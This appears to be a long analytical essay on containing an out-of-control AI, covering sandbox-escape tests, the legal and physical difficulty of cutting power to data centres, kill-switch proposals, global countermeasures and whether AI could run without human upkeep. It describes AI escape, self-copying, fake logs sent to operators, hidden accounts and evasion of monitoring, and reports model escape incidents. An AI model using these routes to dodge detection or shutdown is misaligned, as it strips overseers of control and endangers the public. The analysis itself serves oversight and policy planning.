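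In a second version, the researchers would leave one connection open on purpose and not mention it. This would show how capable a model has to be before an ordinary mistake becomes dangerous. They could also compare solvable tasks with impossible ones to see how many of the escapes happen because a model is stuck.

Anthropic now asks its outside testers to have each model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, before they begin an evaluation. If testers published each model's results along with details of the sandbox, outsiders could follow the trend across models without a special experiment.

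If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of escaping in any run, a few hundred test runs would almost certainly show no escapes, but a company that did 141,006 runs could expect about 14. To be 95% confident that the chance was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 test runs without an escape.

To test a true air gap, researchers would have to put the model's chips inside the sealed area, along with staff doing ordinary work and carrying files in and out under the usual rules. They could hide a harmless marked file inside, instruct the model to get it out, and place receivers around the building to pick up any signals. They should use one file the size of a password and another the size of the weights, because an air gap might let the smaller file out but still contain the larger one.

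## Whether authorities could cut off an AI that is out of control

When a sandbox or an air gap fails, people can still try to disconnect the AI system. The infrastructure view relies on this, and on the claim that people know which places could run a dangerous AI. Even if they do, somebody still has to notice that a system is out of control, work out which machines it is using, have the authority to shut them down, and do so before the system has set itself up elsewhere.

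A group led by the political scientist Jeff Colgan at Brown University concluded in October 2026 that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an AI system fast enough, even if the government had already decided that the system had escaped its operators' control.

### Six steps from detection to a power cut

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. People would climb it only as far as they needed to:

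| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Cut network access and cancel passwords voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
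| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer, or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force others to cut the network links | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the building's operator | Many companies have to act, one missed route is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses machines abroad |

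Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. Many companies rent space for their servers in shared buildings, known as colocation centres, and cutting power to one of these buildings would affect every company in it.

Weaknesses have already appeared in the early steps. Agents under test have shown signs of getting around monitoring, and some have obtained and used passwords and accounts their operators didn't know about.

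To show how the early steps could fail together, Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading closed model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs its agent on rented machines in a colocation centre. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the agent or the hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself under the firm's verified billing details. It demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

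This scenario is more useful than the usual story about an AI that threatens everyone. Colgan and colleagues expect that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The law matters more when the danger is serious but people can still argue about it. However, this scenario may not require a power cut. If the firm learned the truth, it could ask the colocation centre to switch off its servers. Much depends on how long the firm believes the false logs, and on whether it cooperates once someone else tells it what is happening.

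Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why authorities might reach the last step. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to because the system is acting autonomously. The AI may have turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it, or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause all four problems by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent.

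### Finding the right machines

Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown order could fail in five ways. The most relevant to the claim about visibility is that the agent could be difficult to find. They point out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run an escaped system are more numerous, smaller and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it.

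Satellite pictures can reveal a giant training centre, but not four servers in a colocation centre, which might be enough to run a two-trillion-parameter model. To find those servers, investigators would have to trace the agent's network traffic or payments to a hosting company, then ask the company which customer and machines were involved. The agent in the Brown scenario makes this harder by operating under a real customer's account.

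The claim that an AI would be visible is therefore much stronger if it has stayed on its developer's machines than if it has moved. RAND adds that open-weight models are hard to monitor because people can run and change them with little oversight. It recommends that governments track computing resources, which would at least shorten the list of places to search.

### Backup power

Data centres are designed to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over at once and supply power for the short time diesel generators need to start. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

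Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has had several such interruptions. Awesome Capital (2026), a finance blog, reports that a fault on a high-voltage line in February 2025 led about 40 data centres to switch abruptly to backup generators. Together they had been using more power than a million homes. About 70 had dropped off the grid after a similar fault in July 2024. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025, after which data centres ran on backup power for several days.

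An AI running in one of those buildings would probably have kept running through the interruption. To stop it, officials would also have had to order the operator to turn off the generators, or block fuel deliveries and wait for the tanks to run dry. If the tanks held two days' fuel, the AI would have had two more days to copy itself after the grid power went off.

Some new data centers will hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Occam Edge was tracking 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply and an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Cutting the grid connection would have little effect on these sites, but many would depend on a gas pipeline, which someone can also close. New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline for one of the projects in July 2026, before it was built. Another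 off-grid site, in Virginia, lost its gas turbines for 24 hours that month and ran on diesel generators.

Suddenly cutting power to many data centres could also harm the grid. Power stations have to match demand from moment to moment, and The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) explains that the more demand disappears at once, the harder it is for operators to reduce supply before equipment is damaged. The grid operator coped with the losses in Virginia, which were under two gigawatts. ZURB, a design company, describes a larger event outside Washington in which 3.1 gigawatts of data-centre demand left the grid in about 30 seconds.

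Officials could usually disconnect one building from the grid without causing a blackout, because its demand would be small. If they didn't know which building the AI was in and wanted to disconnect all of a region's data centres, they would need to do it in stages to avoid a blackout, which would give the AI more time.

### What American law allows

The obstacles are mainly legal, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), a news article about the Brown paper. Lawmakers who wrote the power grid's rules did not foresee that anyone would urgently need to disconnect an industrial site, or that a program running in one building could threaten people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI could have copied itself to another site.

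Federal officials have emergency powers over electricity and have been using them on data centres. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections, generation and deliveries of electricity in an emergency. *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power*, a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes an order that let the grid operator PJM direct customers to run on their own backup generators from 18 to 20 May 2026. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that by July the Energy Department had issued PJM six such authorisations since May, and a similar one to the operator of a grid that runs from Montana to Louisiana.

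These orders show that the federal government can get data centres off the grid at short notice. But they are meant to save electricity for other customers while the data centres keep working. An order to stop the computers would need a different justification and would have to cover the generators as well.

A determined president might try to stretch the law. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how control of the grid has shifted from expert agencies to the president. In May 2025, for example, the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility to keep open a power plant it had planned to close. Using the same law to switch off a private company's computers would be a much larger step. The essay connects the shift to recent Supreme Court decisions on how to read statutes and on presidential emergency powers, so an objecting company would have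 arguments to make in court.

Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved don't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. They describe cutting grid power as a weak fallback at best. On this view, authorities could still shut the system down, but their speed would depend on judges and on the company that runs the building, because the utility alone could neither act quickly nor be sure that the machines would stop.

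### The race against copying

The Brown analysis covers only systems that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. We can write this condition as an inequality. Disconnection works only if:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the decision < time the system needs to set itself up elsewhere*

Both sides start at the moment the system begins trying to move. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade Research's experiments, so suppose the system needs that long. The response times below are invented:

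| Who stops the system | Detect | Decide | Carry out | Total | If copying takes 30 minutes | If copying takes 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic switch | 15 min | 0 min | 1 min | 16 min | In time | In time |
| Staff on duty | 15 min | 20 min | 10 min | 45 min | Too late | In time |
| Officials with a court order | 15 min | 24 hours | 1 hour | about 25 hours | Too late | Too late |

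A court order within a day would be very fast by legal standards, but in this case it would arrive after the AI had made a chain of 25 to 50 copies. If every copy also made copies, and the number doubled each hour, there would be more than 33 million after 25 hours. A shortage of suitable machines would stop the doubling long before that, but the court order would come too late to do so.

Copying would probably take longer in most real cases, because Palisade's agents did not have to search for their targets. If an agent spent three days looking for a usable machine, the authorities would have time to get their court order, provided somebody had noticed the search.

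Developers can also lengthen the time an AI needs to get out by limiting outgoing data. If a large model needed 200 days to leave its building, as in the earlier example, even a slow court could act in time to stop it, but not in time to stop an agent that only had to send out its instructions.

Detection may take far longer than any other stage. In the Hugging Face case, nearly eight weeks passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to them. Even a perfect off switch would not have helped during those weeks, because nobody knew it was needed.

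Governments can be slower still, because they usually depend on the company to tell them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, but a more dangerous agent would have had three months to spread before the government could consider a shutdown.

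RAND recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report AI incidents. It also notes that nobody has set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, people have to decide under pressure how much evidence is enough to act, and those who would bear the losses from a shutdown may want more evidence than those it would protect.

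Suppose shutting down a site costs $10 million, and leaving an out-of-control AI running would cause $1 billion of harm. Shutting the site down is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the AI is out of control. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, shutting down is worthwhile for the company only above 10%. Between 1% and 10%, it would keep waiting for evidence while hospitals and utilities would want it to act. A government could reduce this difference by making the company liable for more of the harm, or by compensating it for shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary.

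Whether authorities could cut off the AI also depends on when it starts to copy itself. If it starts only after learning that people plan to stop it, authorities can detect the danger and make their decision in secret, and then need only act faster than it can copy itself. They would have to keep the plan off any system the AI can read, perhaps by using the telephone or meeting in person. If the AI has already made a copy elsewhere, they are too late, because disconnecting the original would leave that copy in place.

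### OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training got out of its restricted environment while working on an information-search task and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had almost ideal conditions for stopping it. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

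OpenAI's own account supports this. In its technical report, quoted in Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), OpenAI wrote that staff had the run "manually stopped two and a half hours later". The times also match those in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a summary of the report by the Chinese state broadcaster's correspondent, 吴 (2026), though the summary doesn't mention that the automatic shutdown failed.

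The model ran for a total of up to two hours and 48 minutes after it got out. At 30 to 60 minutes per copy, a system could have made a chain of two to five copies in that time. If the original and every copy had kept copying themselves, four to 32 systems would have been running, including the original.

The model was trying to answer a research question, and there is no report that it tried to copy itself. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones, according to 吴, so its staff may not have felt much urgency. They might have found a quicker way to stop the run if they had seen the model copying its weights.

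Still, OpenAI had nearly every advantage officials in the Brown scenario would lack. The model ran on machines OpenAI controlled, the alarm worked, a person responded within minutes, and nobody needed a judge's permission. OpenAI had also had two months to prepare since the Hugging Face attack, after which it wrote that it needed safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Gizmodo reports that its plans included faster internal escalation and rapid shutdown procedures. The September failure suggests that a company can't count on an automatic switch unless it regularly tests the switch on real training runs.

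OpenAI's response afterwards, however, shows that a leading company will pause work on its best models after a fairly minor incident, without an order from anyone. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until it had fixed the problem and tested the fix. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that this was its second such pause in less than three months. OpenAI also abandoned the training run that had produced the model and planned a new one. Pausing training is an easier sacrifice, though, than withdrawing a product with paying customers, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would switch off a profitable AI.

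### The case that a known site can be switched off

People who think disconnection would work can accept nearly everything in the Brown paper. They claim that if an AI is confined to one known site, whoever runs the site can shut it down. The operator can do this without the utility's help by disconnecting the servers from the batteries and generators as well as from the grid. Many data centres have an emergency power-off button for fires that cuts all of these sources.

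Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems have no single plug to pull because they run across many computers. This makes them harder to shut down if the computers are in many places. Within one building, it can help the operator, since a copy of a model that runs on four servers usually stops working if one of them loses power. A large service runs many copies, but an operator who can switch off a whole hall doesn't have to know which servers run which copy.

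Planning could also remove many legal obstacles. American judges can already approve search warrants by telephone, and a federal court can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other side. Congress could pass a law that defined when an AI shutdown was justified, named the judges on call, and protected operators from lawsuits if they obeyed an order that later proved mistaken. Developers could put a shutdown clause in their model licences, and data centres could put similar clauses in their contracts with tenants. In the Brown scenario, such clauses would let the model's developer or the colocation centre act as soon as either had good evidence, without waiting for the firm to agree.

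None of this would need new technology, and much of it would be cheap. The objection that a court would take too long is therefore partly about the law as it stood in October 2026. Colgan and colleagues present their paper as a diagnosis, not as proof that no law could work.

Planning would help less with the other failures. A judge on call can't sign an order for a building nobody has identified, and American law doesn't give officials control of a server in another country. Faster procedures would also make it easier to shut down the wrong system. If a company's monitors raised 1,000 alarms a year and only one was serious, automatically shutting down at every alarm would interrupt harmless work 999 times. Staff would soon look for ways to disable the automatic shutdown. The company could reserve it for a few clear signs, such as model weights leaving the building, and have people check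 the other alarms.

Drills would show how much planning could shorten the delay. RAND recommends that developers hold regular exercises in which staff practise passing a warning up to the people who can act on it. A government could test the whole process of finding and stopping an agent by placing a harmless one on a rented machine, giving investigators only the complaints of its pretended victims, and timing how long they took to find the machine, get a court order and confirm that the agent had stopped. Disconnection would be a serious defence against many systems if the exercise took four hours, but if it took three weeks, most of the work would still be finding the agent.

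### Proposals for a kill switch

The incidents of 2026 led some politicians to demand a legal power to stop AI systems. A "kill switch" bill was before the US House of Representatives from July. An article published by Rep. Lieu's office argues for a switch and presents OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions by Anthropic's models as warning shots. It quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, who says that vulnerable systems are now so easy to discover that an AI can find them by accident. The British government refused to create a kill switch.

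The term covers different measures. A law could require developers to build a way of stopping their own models, which would help with the third step of the Brown ladder, or let officials order a data centre to shut down, which would help with the fourth. Both measures would be useful against a system on a known company's machines, but they wouldn't stop a copy that had moved abroad. Developers can't rely on a switch built into an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can change the software around it.

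Colgan and colleagues criticise existing policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. It is fair to judge any kill-switch bill by whether it addresses both questions. A law can establish in advance that a cabinet secretary makes the decision, but somebody must still tell the secretary what is happening, find the machines and turn off the generators. The September incident also shows that a legal duty to have a switch would not be enough, so lawmakers would have to require companies to prove periodically that their switches worked.

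There are reasonable arguments for refusing a kill switch. Criminals or a hostile government might gain control of a switch that could turn off many AI systems at once, and they could cause harm with it even if no AI was out of control. A mistaken shutdown would also become more dangerous as hospitals and banks come to depend on AI. These arguments are stronger against one central switch than against requiring each operator to be able to stop its own machines. A government without a dedicated switch would also still have other powers. British ministers can make temporary regulations in a serious emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, though a plan that relied on such broad powers would face the same problem of speed.

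### An AI that has already spread worldwide

Switching off known sites would not be enough once copies were running in many countries. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It assumed an AI that was an imminent catastrophic threat to people or to the government and that could survive without human maintainers. The measures would do more harm than an AI that did not meet both conditions.

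One measure is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that produces high voltages in wires on the ground. The field can peak at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and could destroy small electronic parts connected to it. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field about tenfold, leaving roughly 50 volts across the same wire. Large data centres often have walls that protect well, so the pulse might do more damage to the power lines outside than to the chips.

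The strongest part of the pulse also covers a limited area. An explosion has to be less than 100 kilometres up to produce a field of more than 75% of the maximum, and the field is that strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering 15 million square kilometres, a tenth of the world's land, would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out over time, because each one disturbs the atmosphere and weakens the next pulse until the air recovers.

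Hitting every large data centre in one country would take far fewer weapons, and Vermeer assumes that enough would be available. But an AI spread across small machines in ordinary buildings would not be confined to those data centres. Nobody could know how well the attack would work without trying it. It could cripple the electricity and communications that people would need to fight any surviving copies. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for the start of a nuclear war and fire back. For these reasons, Vermeer thinks such an attack would be highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

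A second option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try interfering with the systems that direct traffic between networks, disrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnecting important equipment. This could slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. But Vermeer doubts a shutdown would be complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes in so many countries. Copies already on local machines would also keep running. People would lose many essential services, probably including some needed to organise a response.

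The remaining option is to send specialised AI programs after the rogue one. Vermeer discusses "hunter/killer" AI and "digital vermin". These would do much less collateral damage than a nuclear explosion, but nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated opponent. They might also get out of control themselves. A program that could find and remove an AI on other people's computers would need many of the skills that made the first one dangerous.

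Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, while Colgan and colleagues leave out international coordination. An AI running on a few hundred machines in a dozen countries falls between these two cases and may be more likely than either. Police have some experience of this with ordinary malware. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers, and later used them to send out an update that removed the program. Emotet returned within a year. Police would have no command servers to seize if copies of an AI ran independently, without the outside instructions that Emotet and Conficker depended on.

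Officials would also have to agree on who or what was responsible for an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought that if an AI was responsible, it had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

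That pessimism partly reflects the scenario, which began after the agents had spread. The disagreement about who was responsible is more informative, because it could arise much earlier, when disconnection might still work. If an attack came from a few rented servers, a committee that suspected China might spend its first day preparing a diplomatic or military response instead of contacting the hosting company. Participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan in place beforehand.

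Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which people could regain control by making extreme sacrifices from those in which they could not regain it at all. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI has fewer systems to attack. Authorities may be unable to tell the two kinds apart on the first day, when they have found one server running the AI and don't yet know whether there are others.

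## Whether AI systems could keep running without human maintenance

An AI that nobody managed to disconnect would still depend on machines that break down. Mueller argued that a data centre cannot maintain itself, so even a hostile AI would still need people. How much protection this gives depends on whether people would stop maintaining the machines and how soon the machines would then fail.

### How long the machines would last

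Suppose that everyone who keeps a data centre going stopped work on the same day. Electricity would usually fail first, and a shortage of new chips would matter last:

| What people do | Roughly when machines would start to stop without it |
|---|---|
| Run the grid and the power stations | Hours to days |
| Deliver fuel | Hours to days for piped gas, weeks for a coal stockpile, up to two years for a nuclear reactor |
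| Repair servers, cooling and network links | Weeks to months |
| Supply new chips | Years |

The times for power and fuel are rough estimates, since nobody has left a large grid running unattended. Hours or days seems a fair guess, because the Texas grid came within five minutes of collapse in February 2021 even with operators running it. A small site could avoid this limit by using its own solar power. Four servers drawing 40 kilowatts would need about 500 ordinary panels in a sunny place, plus batteries for the night and more panels for cooling.

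Chips often develop faults. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of records from Delta, an American research computer with 1,168 GPUs. Errors in the links between chips occurred every 6.9 hours on average across the whole machine, and 66% of them ended the running job. In one case, engineers had to clear a server of work and restart it, which took 23 hours. Each server was still available 99.5% of the time.

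A reset or restart clears many of these faults without physical repair, and an AI that controlled the site's management software could give those commands itself. On Delta, one memory fault lasted 17 days because no monitoring prompted anyone to reset the chip. An AI monitoring its own hardware might clear such a fault sooner.

Broken parts are harder for an AI to deal with. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of monthly failure rates of 2% to 5%, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. If that means 2% to 5% of all machines fail each month, 54% to 78% would still work after a year without repairs.

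A single running copy would fail less often than a training cluster because it uses fewer chips. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a cluster of 3,000 GPUs averages at most 56.6 hours between failures. At the same failure rate per chip, a copy on 32 chips would average about seven months.

Estimates of how long a chip lasts vary widely. Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, reported an unnamed Google architect's view that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. He also calculated a failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. In 54 days, GPU faults interrupted training 148 times and faults in the chips' memory interrupted it another 72 times, which is equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing each year. At that rate, three-quarters would still work after three years. The true failure rate may be lower, because some of the interruptions were probably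 faults that a restart would clear.

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, software engineer Sean Goedecke traces the three-year claim to an anonymous interview and points instead to Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, over 95% of the GPUs survived three years. Survival after six years ranged from over 60% to over 90%, depending on how close a chip was to the cold air. Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load. Companies often replace chips sooner because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but an escaped AI could keep using old ones.

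Staff looked after the cooling and power for all of these chips, so chips left alone would probably fail faster. Still, if 9% of a site's 100,000 chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 39,000 would work after ten years. At 32 chips per copy, that is enough to run about 1,200 copies of the two-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier. People could stop such an AI much sooner by refusing to run the power station than by refusing to make new chips.

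### What it takes to make a chip

An AI system would eventually need new hardware to keep running for decades or to grow. Making an AI chip starts with very pure quartz, which suppliers turn into silicon and slice into wafers. A chip factory then builds up circuits on each wafer in hundreds of steps, using light to print the patterns. The Dutch company ASML sells all the machines that print the finest patterns, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Other factories make the fast memory and join it to the processor.

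Much of the knowledge needed for maintenance is in people's heads. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

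Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the factories would be profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning a new job from textbooks and trial and error. Lee is less sure that the profits would be large, because he thinks factories have already automated most of their routine work. The remaining work is fixing machines when they break, which is also what an AI without human help would most need to do.

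### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, as self-sufficient if the whole set could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Knowing how to run a power station would not be enough if people still did the physical work there, because the AI might not be able to build robots to take over before the power failed.

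In the same essay, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She expects companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as AI can do the work, and expects regulation and physical bottlenecks to delay this by no more than a couple of years. Lee puts the chance of such a population existing within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

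Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks the brains of today's humanoid robots aren't good enough, but that AI companies are improving them quickly. Lee thinks the bodies, especially the hands, are also a long way from good enough. He also thinks machines in the physical world always take longer than people expect. Six years after he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus, the company that made them had grown, but its robots were still not everywhere.

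Lee also stresses repairs. Suppose factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year. After a decade they would be making about ten million a year, which fits Cotra's forecast fairly well. If each robot broke down after a week and nobody could repair it, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time. If each lasted five years, tens of millions would be. The number of working robots therefore depends as much on durability as on production, though durability gets much less publicity.

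Cotra thinks a very capable AI might develop some smaller, biologically inspired technology that reproduces itself, instead of relying on robots and much of today's industry. Lee grants that this is possible but thinks it might take decades to develop. There is much less evidence about this route than about robots, so it mainly adds uncertainty to both forecasts.

### What robots could do in late 2026

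The best factory result comes from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robots. In a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right order in trays, succeeding 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the production line.

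An error rate of 4% may be acceptable where a person can pick up a dropped bracket, but it would be far too high for a repair with many steps. If a robot had a 96% chance of getting each step right and could not correct its mistakes, it would complete a 50-step job only 13% of the time. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous system had never managed the lid or the dustpan.

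General-purpose language models can control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task, the models got only five dishes into the rack.

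Real robots are harder to control. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-evaluation company Playground, reports that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. But progress had sped up. Playground measures it by the leading system's odds of beating an older one, which doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September. If the faster pace lasted another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the tasks, in roughly three minutes each. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter.

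Robots are still far from being able to run a power station or a chip factory. Control software already does much of the routine work in both, and the staff are there largely to handle what it can't, such as a leaking valve, a seized pump or a machine that has started spoiling wafers for no obvious reason. None of the ten simulated tasks resembles this work, and a robot that can't load a dishwasher probably can't take apart a turbine. Swapping a server in a data centre is probably the easiest of these jobs to automate, because the parts are standard and the operator can design the room around the robot.

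The results are evidence against the view that robotics will stagnate. Cotra said that total stagnation over the next couple of years would make her expect self-sufficient AI later, and robotics did not stagnate in 2026. The tests don't measure the cost of robots or how easy they are to repair, which are among the signs Lee wanted to watch.

### People who would do the work anyway

An AI does not have to replace its human workers if they are willing to keep working. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, including miners, builders, power workers and technicians. Almost all of them work for ordinary wages. A technician who replaces a failed part usually doesn't know what the server was computing, and an electricity company supplies whoever pays the bill. An escaped AI with money could pay for this work without persuading anyone to take its side.

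People might also keep a system running after they began to worry about it. If a hospital's records or a bank's payments depended on an AI, managers would have strong reasons to keep it running while someone investigated. Others might help because the AI had deceived them about who employed them, or because they had become attached to it.

Cotra and Lee discuss a more extreme arrangement, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. The workers would need no special training, because the AI would supply the knowledge. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but hopes people would refuse. He also thinks the arrangement would take tens of millions of workers, because so many jobs, such as working at a mine in Chile, have to be done in particular places.

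The number of workers an AI needs matters because a secret is hard to keep among ten million people, and an AI could not threaten them all one by one. If it needed only a few hundred, it might find enough who were willing, or coerce them. But a large number protects people only if the workers know what they are supporting and can agree to stop. Most workers are easy to replace, so scattered refusals would achieve little. A refusal by the few thousand people who run a region's grid would be much more effective, though it would also cut off everyone else's electricity.

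Given this reply, the need for upkeep does not rule out an AI staying out of control for a long time. But it would still limit an AI that relies on willing people. The AI would have to avoid doing anything that would make them stop helping, and it would lose their help if it destroyed the economy that feeds them.

### What the dependence prevents

The weaker version matters most for human extinction. In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate climate change, and asked whether an AI could kill everyone, without judging whether it would want to.

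Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They thought the other two threats could cause extinction but would be immensely difficult to carry out. The Sociable quotes the study as calling the climate scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

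According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without human support, because killing the survivors would take further action after society had started to collapse. Vermeer's team thought an AI that lacked any of the four would fail, but found it plausible that somebody could build one with all of them, perhaps by accident.

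The fourth condition is where the need for human upkeep provides real protection. In late 2026, an AI that killed the people running the grid would soon lose electricity. An AI that understood this and wanted to survive would have a strong reason to wait. The protection is weaker against an AI that didn't care about surviving or misjudged how long its machines would last. Some damage continues after the machine that caused it has stopped. Vermeer notes, for example, that the most powerful greenhouse gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years.

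The need for human maintenance offers much less protection against harm short of extinction. An attack on hospitals or banks could be over in days, long before a shortage of parts affected the computers behind it. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects for food and labour, but this dependence has seldom been enough for their subjects to remove them.

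### How to tell that the dependence had ended

Cotra would like someone to map everything that goes into running AI, from mines to power stations, and count the people still needed at each stage. A yearly count would show how quickly the number was falling. She expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still help, and nobody knows whether the machines could keep running without them. The first warning would therefore be a fall from tens of millions of people to thousands, well before the count reached zero.

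Experiments could settle part of the question sooner. A company could lock the doors of a working data centre for a year, let robots do all the repairs, and publish how many of its servers still worked at the end. An operator could run a power station the same way for a month, with engineers outside ready to step in. The robots would also have to repair one another, using only the spare parts already in the building. A chip factory would be the hardest test. If one ran for a year with nobody inside, recovered from faults its designers had not foreseen, and still made working chips, Lee's 50 years would look much too long, although the factory would still depend on people to mine the quartz.
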